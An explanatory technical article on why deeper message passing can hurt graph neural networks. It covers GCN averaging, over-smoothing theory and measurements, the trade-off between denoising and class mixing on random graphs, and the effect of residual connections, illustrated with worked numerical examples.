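# Why deeper message passing can make graph neural networks less robust

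## How a graph neural network gathers information, and what robustness means

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, which is a set of objects (nodes) and the links between them (edges). For example, a molecule is a graph of atoms and bonds, and a social network is a graph of people and friendships. A GNN computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each node by repeatedly combining the node's vector with those of its neighbours. Each repetition brings in information from farther away in the graph, but more repetitions often make the predictions worse.

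Citation networks are the usual test bed. Each node is a scientific paper, and an edge joins two papers if one cites the other. Each node has features, here a long vector that records which words from a fixed vocabulary occur in the paper. Node classification means predicting a label for every node, such as the paper's field, from a small number of known labels. Cora, a widely used citation network, has 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links, 1,433 word features and seven classes. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, gave their model all the features and links but only 20 labels per class, or 140 labelled papers. It classified 81.5% of the test papers correctly, while a comparable network that used only the words got 55.1% right. On Pubmed, a larger citation network, the links helped less, raising accuracy from 71.4% to 79.0%.

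### One layer of a GCN

Kipf and Welling's model is the graph convolutional network (GCN), and most of the later models are variations on it. One layer computes

H′ = σ(ÂHW)

where H is a table with one row per node, holding the current vectors, and H′ is the table after the layer. In the first layer H is simply the table of input features. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, break the layer into three steps.

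The averaging step, also called message passing, is the product ÂH, and it is the only step that uses the graph. The matrix Â records which nodes are linked, with an added link from each node to itself and a correction for the number of neighbours. If node i has dᵢ neighbours, its own vector gets the weight 1/(dᵢ + 1) and the vector of a neighbour j gets 1/√((dᵢ + 1)(dⱼ + 1)). For example, a paper with three neighbours gives its own vector a weight of 1/4. A neighbour that also has three links gets a weight of 1/4 too, but one with 99 links gets only 1/20. The weights need not add up to one, so the usual word "average" is slightly loose.

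The layer then multiplies every averaged vector by a weight matrix W, which is the same for all nodes. Finally, it applies an activation function σ, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero, to make the layer nonlinear. In the last layer, a softmax replaces σ and turns each node's numbers into class probabilities. Training adjusts the weight matrices to reduce the error on the labelled nodes.

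Without the averaging, a GCN is an ordinary neural network that classifies each paper on its own, the same network that got 55.1% on Cora. Each GCN layer therefore both extends a node's reach by one hop and adds another trained layer. Most of the dispute about depth comes from this coupling, because in a plain GCN the two always increase together.

### How fast the reach grows

After one layer, a node's vector depends on its direct neighbours. After two, it also depends on their neighbours, because the second layer averages vectors that already include information from the first layer's averaging. A node's receptive field is the set of nodes whose input features can affect its output, and with k layers it includes every node within k hops.

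In a graph without loops where every node has ten neighbours, the first three layers bring in 10, 90 and 810 new nodes. Each newly reached node adds only nine more, because its tenth link leads back the way it came. The information from all these nodes has to fit into a vector of fixed size, so some of it can be lost, which is called over-squashing.

More rounds of message passing also shift the makeup of a node's vector from its own features toward those of distant nodes. Ignoring the trained weights and counting only the averaging in that ten-neighbour graph, a node's own features make up 1/11 of its vector after one round, about 9%. After three rounds they make up 31/1,331, a little over 2%, while the 810 nodes at three hops together make up 61%, though each contributes very little. *Predict then Propagate* (Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2018) describes the same effect in terms of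 random walks. In expectation, the influence of one node on another in a k-layer GCN follows the probability that a random walk of k steps gets from one to the other.

Real graphs are less regular. Cora has only about four links per paper, and a node's reach stops growing once it covers the whole connected graph. In the four citation and co-author graphs that Klicpera and colleagues used, the average distance between two nodes was between five and ten hops, so a node in a two-layer GCN receives no information from most of the graph. They saw this as a limitation, especially for papers at the edge of the network or far from any labelled one.

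### Models that separate reach from trained layers

Klicpera and colleagues argued that neighbourhood size and network depth are independent choices, and that the GCN ties them together for no good reason. Several models separate the two, so an experimenter can change one while holding the other fixed.

Wu and colleagues made the simplest of these, Simple Graph Convolution (SGC). They suspected that most of a GCN's benefit came from the averaging, so they deleted the activations between layers. Without activations, a chain of weight matrices collapses into a single matrix Θ, and the whole model becomes

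Y = softmax(ÂᵏXΘ)

SGC averages the input features X over the graph k times, then trains a single layer on the result. The averaging has no weights to train, so it can be done once, before training. On Cora the model has 1,433 × 7 = 10,031 weights whether k is 2 or 20. Wu and colleagues found that its accuracy was comparable to a GCN's on citation and social networks. On their largest dataset, a graph from Reddit, it trained up to a hundred times faster than FastGCN, a GCN variant built for speed.

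APPNP, the model of Klicpera and colleagues, reverses the order. A small neural network first makes a prediction H₀ for each node from that node's features alone. The model then spreads these predictions over the graph by repeating

Z′ = (1 − α)ÂZ + αH₀

starting from Z = H₀. In their experiments the small network had two trained layers, α was usually 0.1, and ten repetitions were enough. The term αH₀ is a residual connection, a link that adds an earlier vector back in at a later stage. It keeps each node anchored to its own starting point. Written out for ten repetitions, the final vector is 10% the node's own prediction, 9% the once-averaged one, 8.1% the twice-averaged one and so on, with 35% left for the prediction averaged ten times. However long the process runs, the node's own share never disappears. SGC has no such anchor.

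Residual connections come in two forms that are easy to confuse. Kipf and Welling had already tried the ordinary kind, from image recognition, which adds the previous layer's vectors: H′ = σ(ÂHW) + H. Those vectors are themselves the product of earlier averaging. According to Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Deep Graph Convolutional Networks*, this only slows the decline that comes with depth. Their own model, GCNII, uses an initial residual connection, which goes back to the start as in APPNP, but it keeps a weight matrix and an activation in every layer:

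H′ = σ( ((1 − α)ÂH + αH₀) ((1 − β)I + βW) )

The first bracket is the APPNP step, with α at 0.1 or 0.2. In the second bracket, I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and β controls how much the trained weights can change the vector. Chen and colleagues shrink β with depth, roughly as λ/ℓ in layer ℓ with λ constant, so the late layers mostly average. If β were zero, GCNII would be APPNP with activation functions added.

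Chen and colleagues regard APPNP as effectively a shallow model. It gathers information from distant nodes, but each step is a linear combination, which they think gives up the expressive power of a deep nonlinear network. Klicpera and colleagues don't see this as a loss, so the two groups disagree partly about whether the extra trained layers of a deep GNN are worth having at all. GCNII's success is also hard to interpret because the model changes two things at once. The initial residual limits how much the extra hops can change a node's representation, and the identity matrix limits how much the extra trained layers can change it.

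### Homophily

Averaging over neighbours makes sense if neighbours tend to share a class. This tendency is called homophily, and the tendency of linked nodes not to share a class is called heterophily. For example, in a graph of five papers, three are on neural networks and are all linked to one another, and one of these three is also linked to two papers on genetics. Three of the five edges join papers of the same class, so the edge homophily, which is the fraction of such edges, is 3/5 = 0.6.

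Node homophily is instead the average, over all nodes, of the share of each node's neighbours that have its class. That share is 2/4 for the well-connected paper, 1 for the other two neural-network papers and 0 for both genetics papers, so the average is 0.5. *Mixture of Scope Experts at Test* (Deng, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) works mostly with the share for each node, because a single number for the whole graph hides the differences between nodes. In this example, averaging over neighbours would pull the genetics papers towards the wrong class and help the two neural-network papers whose neighbours all share their class.

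Raw homophily figures can also be misleadingly high when one class is much larger than the rest. Deng and colleagues cite the dataset genius, where about 80% of the nodes belong to one class. Its edge homophily is 0.618, but links placed at random would join two nodes of that class about 64% of the time. A measure that corrects for class sizes gives 0.080. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) adds that a graph's labels can be homophilous while its features are not.

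### Three meanings of robustness

A model is robust if it still performs well when the data are worse than, or different from, what its designers expected. For graphs, *Recent Advances in Reliable Deep Graph Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between random noise, deliberate attack and distribution shift.

Random noise is unintended error in the data. If A stands for the edges, X for the features and Y for the labels, the model gets A + εₐ, X + εₓ and Y + ε_y, where each ε is some error. For example, laboratory measurements contain protein interactions that do not exist, and people on social networks fill in false profiles. Unlike errors in a set of separate photographs, errors in a graph can spread. A wrong feature vector in a GNN enters the averages of all its neighbours, and with more layers the averages of their neighbours. Li and colleagues call message passing "a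 double-edged sword" on noisy data for this reason.

In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately changes the graph, keeping it close to the original while trying to make the model's error as large as possible. In a citation network, that could mean adding a few fake citations aimed at one paper. An attacker can do more harm than random errors with the same number of changes by choosing where to make them, so researchers need to test the two separately. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) adds up to 30% random edges in one set of experiments and runs two attack algorithms in another.

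Distribution shift occurs when the training data and the data in use come from different distributions, P_train ≠ P_test, even if neither contains errors. For example, a drug-discovery model may be given molecules with a chemical skeleton absent from its training set, or the structure of a financial network may change over the years.

Good results on one of these tests are weak evidence of good results on the others. *From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure* (2026) varied label noise and feature shift separately in 410 runs on a synthetic homophilous graph. The models predicted a number for each node, and their error stayed fairly stable until the label noise ratio reached about 50%. Under an extreme feature shift, the error rose by a factor of 48 to 316. The two amounts of corruption are not comparable, because no common scale relates 50% label noise to an "extreme" shift, and label noise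 does not spread through message passing the way edge or feature noise does.

Calling deep GNNs "less robust" can also mean either that they are less accurate on noisy graphs or that they lose more accuracy when noise is added. Suppose a two-layer model scores 80% on a clean graph and 74% on a noisy one, while an eight-layer model scores 60% and 58%. The deep model is worse on both graphs, but it loses only 2 points to the noise, compared with 6 for the shallow model. Only a larger drop shows that depth makes a model more sensitive to noise, and many experiments report accuracy at each depth without separating that drop from lower accuracy overall.

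### Where the error can come from

Plain GCNs usually peak at a few layers: Kipf and Welling got their best results with two or three, and Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026), in *Position*, who tried depths from 2 to 64, got theirs with two on all seven of their datasets. Deng and colleagues argue that no single cause explains this, and they split a model's error on unseen data into three parts so as to tell the causes apart:

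R(f) = R̂(f\*) + [R̂(f) − R̂(f\*)] + [R(f) − R̂(f)]

Here f is the trained model, and f\* is the same architecture with the weights that fit the training data best. R̂ is error on the training data, and R is error on the whole population. Suppose f\* has 5% training error, while f has 12% training error and 30% error on new nodes. Then 5 percentage points are representation error, caused by the limits of the architecture; 7 are optimisation error, caused by imperfect training; and 18 are generalisation error, also called the generalisation gap.

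Over-smoothing happens when repeated averaging makes the node vectors too alike to tell apart. It raises the representation error because no choice of weights can separate nodes whose vectors have become identical. Gradients that vanish or become unstable as they pass back through many layers raise the optimisation error. Overfitting raises the generalisation error.

If distant neighbours bring in noise, the damage can appear as either representation error or generalisation error. When the average over a large neighbourhood no longer contains any information about the class, even the best weights may fail on the training nodes, which is representation error. But with 140 labelled papers and 1,433 features, a model can often fit its training nodes, noise included, and the damage then appears as generalisation error.

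Training accuracy is the quickest check. A deep GNN that does well on its training nodes but badly on new ones has a generalisation problem. If it also does badly on the training nodes, the cause is the architecture or the training, which are harder to tell apart because f\* is usually impossible to compute.

Remedies that reduce one kind of error can also increase another. Deng and colleagues point out that residual connections help gradients pass through a deep network but widen the generalisation gap, and that GCNII limits overfitting while reducing expressive power. Chen and colleagues would dispute the second claim, since they prove that GCNII can combine information from different hops with arbitrary weights, which a plain GCN cannot do.

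The split assumes that new nodes come from the same population as the training nodes. Under distribution shift they come from a different population, and an attack changes the graph itself. In both cases the last bracket combines ordinary overfitting with the effect of the change, so a model with a small gap on a standard test set can have a large gap in deployment.

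## The view that repeated averaging makes nodes indistinguishable

The most common explanation for the poor results of deep GNNs is over-smoothing. The argument goes back to *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Li, Han and Wu, 2018), which also describes the averaging that causes over-smoothing as the main reason GCNs work.

### Why some smoothing helps

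Laplacian smoothing is a technique from surface design that evens out values over a network of points. It replaces the value xᵢ at each point with

yᵢ = (1 − γ)xᵢ + γ × (the mean of x over i and its neighbours)

where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, each point simply takes the average of itself and its neighbours. The averaging step of a GCN is almost the same operation. It divides by √((dᵢ + 1)(dⱼ + 1)) where the plain average divides by dᵢ + 1. A GCN layer is therefore one round of smoothing followed by an ordinary trained layer.

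Li, Han and Wu measured how much smoothing contributes to accuracy on Cora, with 20 labels per class. Without the graph, a network with one trained layer classified 53.1% of papers correctly, and a network with two classified 55.9% correctly. A GCN reached 70.8% with one layer and 79.8% with two. Papers in the same cluster tend to cite one another, so smoothing makes their vectors similar, and a classifier trained on a few of them can then recognise the rest. But some citations link different clusters, so smoothing can also make vectors from different clusters similar.

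### Four papers in a chain

In a small example of continued smoothing, four papers form a chain in which each cites the next. Papers 1 and 2 are about neural networks, and papers 3 and 4 are about genetics. Each paper has one feature, which is 1 if the paper contains a certain word that only the neural-network papers use, and 0 otherwise.

Papers 1 and 4 have one neighbour each, so their own values have a weight of 1/2. Papers 2 and 3 have two neighbours each, so their own values and the link between them have a weight of 1/3. The links between papers 1 and 2 and between papers 3 and 4 have a weight of 1/√(2 × 3) = 0.408. Leaving out the trained weights, one round of averaging gives paper 1 the value 0.5 × 1 + 0.408 × 1 = 0.908. Paper 2 gets 0.408 + 0.333 = 0.742 and paper 3 gets 0.333. Paper 4 stays at 0 because the nearest paper containing the word is two hops away.

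| Rounds | Paper 1 (neural networks) | Paper 2 (neural networks) | Paper 3 (genetics) | Paper 4 (genetics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.908 | 0.742 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.757 | 0.729 | 0.358 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.676 | 0.671 | 0.418 | 0.214 |
| 5 | 0.567 | 0.613 | 0.477 | 0.323 |
| 10 | 0.470 | 0.559 | 0.531 | 0.420 |
| 20 | 0.446 | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.444 |
| Limit | 0.445 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.445 |

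For seven rounds, a single cutoff separates the two subjects. In the eighth, paper 3 (0.518) overtakes paper 1 (0.492), and no cutoff works. In the limit, papers 1 and 4 have the same value, as do papers 2 and 3, although the papers in each pair have different subjects. Each paper's final value depends on its number of neighbours and no longer on its subject.

Li, Han and Wu proved that this happens in general. In each connected part of a graph, repeated GCN averaging takes the value at node i to

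√(dᵢ + 1) × S, where S = Σⱼ √(dⱼ + 1) xⱼ / Σⱼ (dⱼ + 1)

S is the same for every node. In the example it is (1.414 + 1.732)/10 = 0.315, which gives 0.445 for papers with one neighbour and 0.545 for papers with two. If the nodes have many features, each feature has its own S, so the node vectors end up pointing in the same direction and differ only in length.

Attention models have a slightly different limit. A graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight each node gives to each of its neighbours, and each node's weights add up to one. This averaging leaves the nodes unchanged once they all have the same vector, so all nodes in a connected graph approach the same vector, however many neighbours each has. If every node in the chain weighted itself and its neighbours equally, all four papers would end at 0.5.

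Li, Han and Wu also ran untrained GCNs of one to five layers, with random weights, on a social network of 34 members of a karate club that had split into two factions. Two layers separated the factions fairly well, and three or more mixed them up. When they trained GCNs on citation networks, accuracy fell drastically beyond two layers, but they did not blame smoothing for this and wrote that it was "probably due to overfitting".

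### How fast the differences disappear

The eigenvectors of Â explain this convergence. Each is a pattern of values over the nodes that a round of averaging multiplies by a fixed number, its eigenvalue. The pattern √(dᵢ + 1) has eigenvalue 1, so averaging leaves it unchanged. In a connected graph where every node also has a link to itself, all the other eigenvalues lie strictly between −1 and 1. Any set of starting values is a sum of these patterns, and k rounds multiply each pattern by the kth power of its eigenvalue. As k grows, every pattern except √(dᵢ + 1) therefore shrinks toward zero. In the chain of papers, the eigenvalues are 1, 0.729, 0.167 and −0.229. The pattern with eigenvalue 0.729 separates the two subjects, so each round removes about 27% of the difference between them.

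A real GCN also has weight matrices and activations, which could in principle restore what the averaging removes. Oono and Suzuki (2019), in *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification*, included both. They measured the distance d(H) between the table of node vectors H and the nearest table in which every column is a multiple of √(dᵢ + 1) on each connected part. Such a table contains nothing about a node except its number of neighbours and which part of the graph it is in. They proved that after k layers

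d(Hₖ) ≤ (sλ)ᵏ d(H₀)

Here λ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of Â other than 1, so it corresponds to the pattern that fades most slowly. The factor s is the largest singular value of any weight matrix, which is the most that any of them can stretch a vector. In each layer, the averaging multiplies the distance by at most λ, and the weights multiply it by at most s. The ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, cannot increase the distance.

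If sλ is below 1, the distance shrinks exponentially with depth. In the chain of papers λ is 0.729, so this happens whenever s is below 1/0.729 = 1.37. With s = 1.2, sλ is 0.874, and after 20 layers at most 7% of the original distance is left. If s is below 1, the vectors themselves shrink to zero. This is zero-collapse, and it would happen even without averaging. With s = 2, sλ is 1.46, so the upper bound grows with depth and does not show whether the network over-smooths.

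For real citation networks the condition is very strict, because sparse graphs contain groups of nodes with few links to the rest, and differences between these groups fade slowly. Oono and Suzuki calculated that 1/λ is about 1.0036 for Cora, 1.0013 for CiteSeer and 1.0096 for PubMed, so the theorem does not cover a GCN on Cora with s = 1.01. Even with s exactly 1, the bound guarantees only that the distance halves within about 190 layers, whereas trained GCNs get worse within ten layers. Oono and Suzuki acknowledge that on sparse graphs the theorem applies to "very limited GCNs".

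They therefore tested it on a denser graph, made by adding 2,495 random edges to Cora, which raised the threshold to 1.11. They scaled the weight matrices to a chosen s and trained networks of different depths. With three layers, accuracy was 27% for s = 1 and 31% for s = 1.05, close to the 30% from always guessing the largest class. It was 58% for s = 3 and 66% for s = 10. When they let the weights train freely, s stayed above the threshold. These results fit the theorem, since networks below the threshold learned almost nothing. But the theorem cannot explain why the networks with s = 10, for which sλ is about 9, also got worse with depth, falling from 66% at three layers to 44% at nine.

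Researchers still cite both papers as the reason to keep GNNs shallow. For example, *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) used two-layer GCNs because deeper ones "tend to suffer from over-smoothing", citing Li, Han and Wu as well as Oono and Suzuki. Its experiments include Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, the three graphs on which the theorem covers almost no networks.

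In *Over-Smoothing Effect of Graph Convolutional Networks*, Sun trained plain GCNs with two to six layers on Cora and found that training and test accuracy fell together as depth increased. The fall in training accuracy rules out overfitting. Sun considers six layers too few for gradients to vanish, and so attributes the drop to over-smoothing. But Sun did not check the gradients, so a training problem could still explain the drop.

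Sun also uses the bound to derive the depth at which smoothing sets in. A depth of log ε / log(sλ) layers is enough to reduce the distance to a fraction ε of its starting value. With s = 1 and ε = 1%, that is 15 layers for the chain of papers and about 1,270 for Cora. Most of Cora's differences could fade much sooner, since the formula follows the slowest pattern to fade, but 1,270 layers is far beyond the depths at which GCNs actually fail.

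### Measuring smoothness

If the theory does not settle whether a given network has over-smoothed, the alternative is to measure it. The usual measure is the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared differences between neighbours:

E(H) = Σ over edges (i, j) of ‖hᵢ/√(dᵢ + 1) − hⱼ/√(dⱼ + 1)‖²

where hᵢ is the vector of node i. Dividing by √(dᵢ + 1) makes the energy zero exactly at a GCN's limit. For a GAT, whose limit is one common vector, the division is unnecessary.

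The energy also falls if all the vectors get shorter, so the norm-normalised version divides E(H) by ‖H‖², the sum of the squared entries of H. Mean average distance (MAD) averages one minus the cosine of the angle between each pair of neighbouring vectors, so it ignores length. The numerical rank, which does not use the edges, is the sum of the squared singular values of H divided by the largest squared singular value. It equals 1 when all the node vectors are multiples of a single vector.

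The chain of papers shows how these behave. Suppose each paper has a second feature, for a word that only the genetics papers use, so the starting vectors are (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1). The last column of the table gives the results of the same ten rounds of averaging, but with weights that double every vector in every layer.

| Measure | Start | After 10 rounds | After 10 rounds, with doubling |
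|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet energy | 0.70 | 0.0009 | 940 |
| Norm-normalised energy | 0.175 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Mean average distance | 0.33 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| Numerical rank | 2 | 1.002 | 1.002 |

Doubling multiplies all the vectors by the same number, so it doesn't change how well a classifier can separate the papers. But it raises the plain energy from almost zero to 940, which would normally count as proof that the network has not over-smoothed.

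Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025), in *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and More*, did the same with several architectures on Cora, over 50 random seeds. With ordinary weights W, adding layers made the Dirichlet energy of a GCN collapse and that of GIN explode. GIN sums the neighbours' vectors, whereas a GCN averages them. With weights 2W, the GCN's energy exploded too. The GCN's norm-normalised energy stayed almost flat with both sets of weights, but it fell for the GAT and GraphSAGE models. They conclude that over-smoothing is not a universal property of GNNs, and that the GCN's vectors were changing in scale without necessarily becoming smoother.

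The second conclusion is doubtful because they define the energy with the plain difference hᵢ − hⱼ, without dividing by √(dᵢ + 1). At a GCN's limit, the vectors of neighbours still differ if their numbers of neighbours differ, so this energy never reaches zero. In the chain of papers, its normalised version settles at about 0.02. A completely over-smoothed GCN would therefore also produce a flat curve. At a GAT's limit, all nodes share one vector, so the plain version does go to zero, and the GAT's curve did fall.

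### Trained and untrained networks

Many of the published curves of decaying energy come from very deep networks with random weights. Small random weights shrink the vectors in every layer, so the energy decays whether or not the network would have over-smoothed after training. Zhang, Deidda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?* that such tests are weak evidence about the networks people use. They list Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica among researchers who relied on unreliable measures to show that over-smoothing had not occurred.

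Zhang and colleagues trained separate GCNs and GATs at eight depths from 2 to 24 layers, with ten networks for each depth, on seven datasets. They computed the correlation between a network's accuracy and the logarithm of each over-smoothing measure. A measure that tracks the damage from over-smoothing should fall as accuracy falls, giving a correlation near 1. Dirichlet energy averaged −0.72, so it usually rose as the networks got worse. A norm-normalised version averaged 0.40 and MAD averaged 0.16. Numerical rank averaged 0.84, and effective rank, a related measure that gives more weight to the smaller singular values, averaged 0.91. In a separate test on untrained networks of 300 layers, the normalised energies and the ranks mostly behaved alike, so the normalised energies' weaker correlation with accuracy is easy to miss without training.

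These are the best measurements in favour of the over-smoothing account, because they concern trained networks at realistic depths. They show that the vectors in deep, inaccurate networks lie close to a single line. However, rank and accuracy both tend to fall with depth, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. A deep network that failed to train for some other reason could easily have low-rank vectors too.

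Oono and Suzuki had suggested removing random edges as a remedy, because averaging smooths a sparser graph more slowly. Zhang and colleagues tested this with DropEdge, which deletes edges at random during training, using a probability of one half in each layer. A 24-layer GCN still had only 25% of the accuracy of a two-layer one, so slower smoothing did not prevent the loss of accuracy. With a residual connection to the input features, the deep network was as accurate as the shallow one. All the measures then correlated poorly with accuracy, though accuracy now varied too little for them to track.

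### Whether the information is really gone

Oono and Suzuki's theorem and the corresponding proof for attention models both require bounded weights. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica object that no proof shows collapse under realistic training. Zhang and colleagues removed the bound for one case, a GCN with random weight matrices and no activations. They proved that the part of H outside the uninformative pattern becomes negligible relative to the part inside it, however large the weights are. Random weights scale both parts by about the same factor, so they cannot offset the averaging, which shrinks only the part outside the pattern.

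Trained weights are not random, so they can pick out the small differences that remain between nodes after averaging. After ten rounds in the chain of papers, the two features of paper 1 are 0.470 and 0.420, and those of paper 4 are the reverse. The vectors have collapsed by every measure that ignores scale. But a final layer that subtracts the second feature from the first gives 0.050, 0.028, −0.028 and −0.050 for the four papers. The subtraction cancels the part the features share, and the sign of what remains gives the correct class for all four. In exact arithmetic this works after any finite number of rounds. This example has no noise. With noisy features, the remainder is useful only if averaging within each subject has cancelled the noise faster than averaging across subjects has mixed their features.

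Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica similarly point out that a smoothness measure can register a collapse when the classes have become easier to separate, because the nodes of each class have collapsed to a point of their own. Accuracy can also fall without a collapse in the measure. They cite an experiment by Rusch and colleagues on GCNs with and without a bias term, a trained constant that each layer adds to its output. Both kinds became less accurate with depth, but the Dirichlet energy collapsed only in the one without the bias. Rank has the same limitation, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, since random features with random labels have a high rank but no model can classify them.

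## The view that distant neighbours add more noise than signal

Oono and Suzuki's theorem describes what happens after very many layers, but trained GCNs get worse within ten. *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) explains this early decline by separating two effects that occur in every round of message passing. Averaging nodes of the same class cancels their individual noise (denoising), while averaging nodes of different classes blurs the difference between the classes (mixing). Another hop helps only while it cancels noise faster than it blurs the classes, so extra hops start to hurt long before all the nodes look alike.

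### Both effects on a random graph

They calculated the two effects on the contextual stochastic block model, a random graph whose classes, edges and noise the researcher controls. It has N nodes in two classes of equal size. An edge joins two nodes of the same class with probability p, and two nodes of different classes with a smaller probability q. Each node has one feature, the mean of its class (μ₁ or μ₂) plus random noise of variance σ². The network replaces each node's value with the plain average of its neighbours' values n times, then classifies the nodes. It has no trained weights between the rounds, so only the averaging can cause a decline.

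On average, a share p/(p + q) of a node's neighbours have its class. After one round the mean of class 1 is therefore (pμ₁ + qμ₂)/(p + q), and the mean of class 2 is (pμ₂ + qμ₁)/(p + q). The gap between them is (p − q)/(p + q) times the old gap. Each further round shrinks it by the same factor, so after n rounds

μ₂⁽ⁿ⁾ − μ₁⁽ⁿ⁾ = ((p − q)/(p + q))ⁿ (μ₂ − μ₁)

The noise shrinks too, because an average of m independent noise values has variance σ²/m. With ten neighbours per node, a node averages ten noise values in the first round and roughly a hundred in the second, so the variance falls about tenfold per round. It cannot fall below σ²/N, because the graph has only N noise values to average, and it reaches σ²/N only if every node has the same number of neighbours. If half the nodes have 2 neighbours and half have 18, the well-connected nodes count for more in the average, and the lowest possible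 variance is 1.64σ²/N.

The accuracy depends on the ratio of these two quantities:

z = (half the gap between the class means) / (standard deviation of the noise)

A cutoff halfway between the two means classifies a share Φ(z) of the nodes correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. No classifier that uses one node's value at a time can do better.

### An example with 1,000 nodes

Suppose a graph has 1,000 nodes with ten neighbours each, eight of them from the node's own class. Then (p − q)/(p + q) is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If we ignore paths that double back, each round multiplies the gap between the class means by 0.6 and the standard deviation of the noise by 1/√10 = 0.316, until the noise reaches its minimum of 1/√1,000 = 0.032. The last column assumes that the raw class means are half a standard deviation apart, as in Wu, Chen and colleagues' experiments, so z starts at 0.25.

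| Rounds | Gap between classes | Noise | Separation relative to raw features | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.316 | 1.9 | 68% |
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.100 | 3.6 | 82% |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.032 | 6.8 | 96% |
| 4 | 0.130 | 0.032 | 4.1 | 85% |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.032 | 2.5 | 73% |
| 6 | 0.047 | 0.032 | 1.5 | 64% |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.9 | 59% |

The network is most accurate after three rounds of message passing, and after seven it is slightly less accurate than it would be with no graph. The gap shrinks by 40% in every round, including the first three. Accuracy starts to drop in the fourth round because the noise stops decreasing.

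Paths in real graphs double back, so after two rounds a tenth of a node's value is its own original feature, returned through its neighbours, and less of the noise has cancelled. With a rough correction for this, the separation is 2.6, 2.9 and 2.8 after two, three and four rounds. The peak is lower and flatter than without the correction, but it still comes after three rounds.

Choosing the wrong depth also matters less when each node's own features predict its class well. With d independent features of this kind, z is √d times as large at every depth. With 100 of them, accuracy is 99.4% on the raw features and 98.7% after seven rounds.

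### Why the best depth is small

The noise stops falling once a node has no new nodes left to reach. With ten neighbours per node, three hops reach at most 911 of the 1,000 nodes, counting the node itself, and only if no two paths lead to the same node, as the example assumes. In a real random graph some paths do, so three hops reach fewer nodes, but the fourth reaches almost all the rest. Later rounds average the same noise values again, but mixing continues at the same rate because a fifth of every node's neighbours still belong to the other class.

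The turning point is therefore close to the graph's diameter, the largest number of hops between any two nodes. In a random graph of this kind the diameter is about log N / log(Np). The theory assumes that Np is larger than log N, which makes the best depth at most of order log N / log log N. Wu, Chen and colleagues put this at about 8 for a million nodes, using base-ten logarithms. Natural logarithms give about 5. Neither figure predicts the best depth for a particular graph, because "of order" leaves out a constant factor. The formula does imply that the best depth grows extremely slowly with the size of the graph.

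The more detailed bounds, which use the link probabilities p and q and the noise, are better for predicting a given graph's best depth. On random graphs with 2,000 nodes, they predicted it accurately, and the best depth increased with p. A model tuned on one graph may therefore have the wrong depth for a graph with different link probabilities.

They also measured both effects on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. The class means moved closer together with each round of averaging, while the variance within each class fell and then levelled off after a few rounds, as in the random graph. These measurements show that the trade-off exists in real data, but not how much of a trained GCN's decline it accounts for.

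Wu, Chen and colleagues use the diameter to explain why deep networks work for images but not for graphs. In an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, opposite corners are about 2,000 steps apart, so a network needs many layers to combine distant regions. In a social network with a million members, almost everyone may be within ten hops of everyone else.

### Residual connections weaken both effects

APPNP adds a fraction α of each node's starting vector back in every round, which was meant to make a wide reach safe. In the block model, it does stop the classes from merging. However many rounds it runs, the gap between class means stays above

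(p + q) / (p + ((2 − α)/α)q)

of its original size. In the example with α = 0.1, that is 5/23, or about 22%. But the node's own noise stays as well. The final value always includes at least 10% of the node's original feature, so the standard deviation of the noise cannot fall below 0.1, compared with 0.032 for plain averaging.

In the idealised example, APPNP's separation is about 2.1, 3.4, 3.2 and 2.6 after one to four rounds, then levels off near 2. With plain averaging, separation peaks at 6.8 and then falls towards zero. So the residual connection helps when a network is too deep, but a plain network of the right depth does better. Allowing for paths that double back brings the two peaks closer, to roughly 2.5 and 2.9.

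Wu, Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on random graphs. APPNP lost less accuracy at large depths in all three of their settings. On larger graphs and on graphs with stronger communities, its accuracy still peaked at a shallow depth, and that peak was below the plain network's.

### Noise that all nodes share

Other work on the same kind of random graph found that accuracy need not fall after the peak. After many rounds, every node averages over the whole graph with almost the same weights, so the remaining noise is almost the same for every node and shifts all the values up or down together. This hurts a classifier whose cutoff is fixed halfway between the classes' original means, because the shift can push both classes to the same side of the cutoff. Subtracting the average over all nodes would remove the shift and keep the difference between the classes, much as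 subtracting one feature from the other did in the chain of papers.

Wang, Baranwal and Fountoulakis (2024), in *Analysis of Corrected Graph Convolutions*, removed the source of this shared shift, the pattern that averaging leaves unchanged. They proved that each round can then reduce the error exponentially until it reaches a saturation level, after which further rounds do not increase it. They also found gains in classifying every node correctly for up to about log n / log log n rounds, where n is the number of nodes. Wu, Chen and colleagues' analysis gives the same order but differs on the effect of further rounds.

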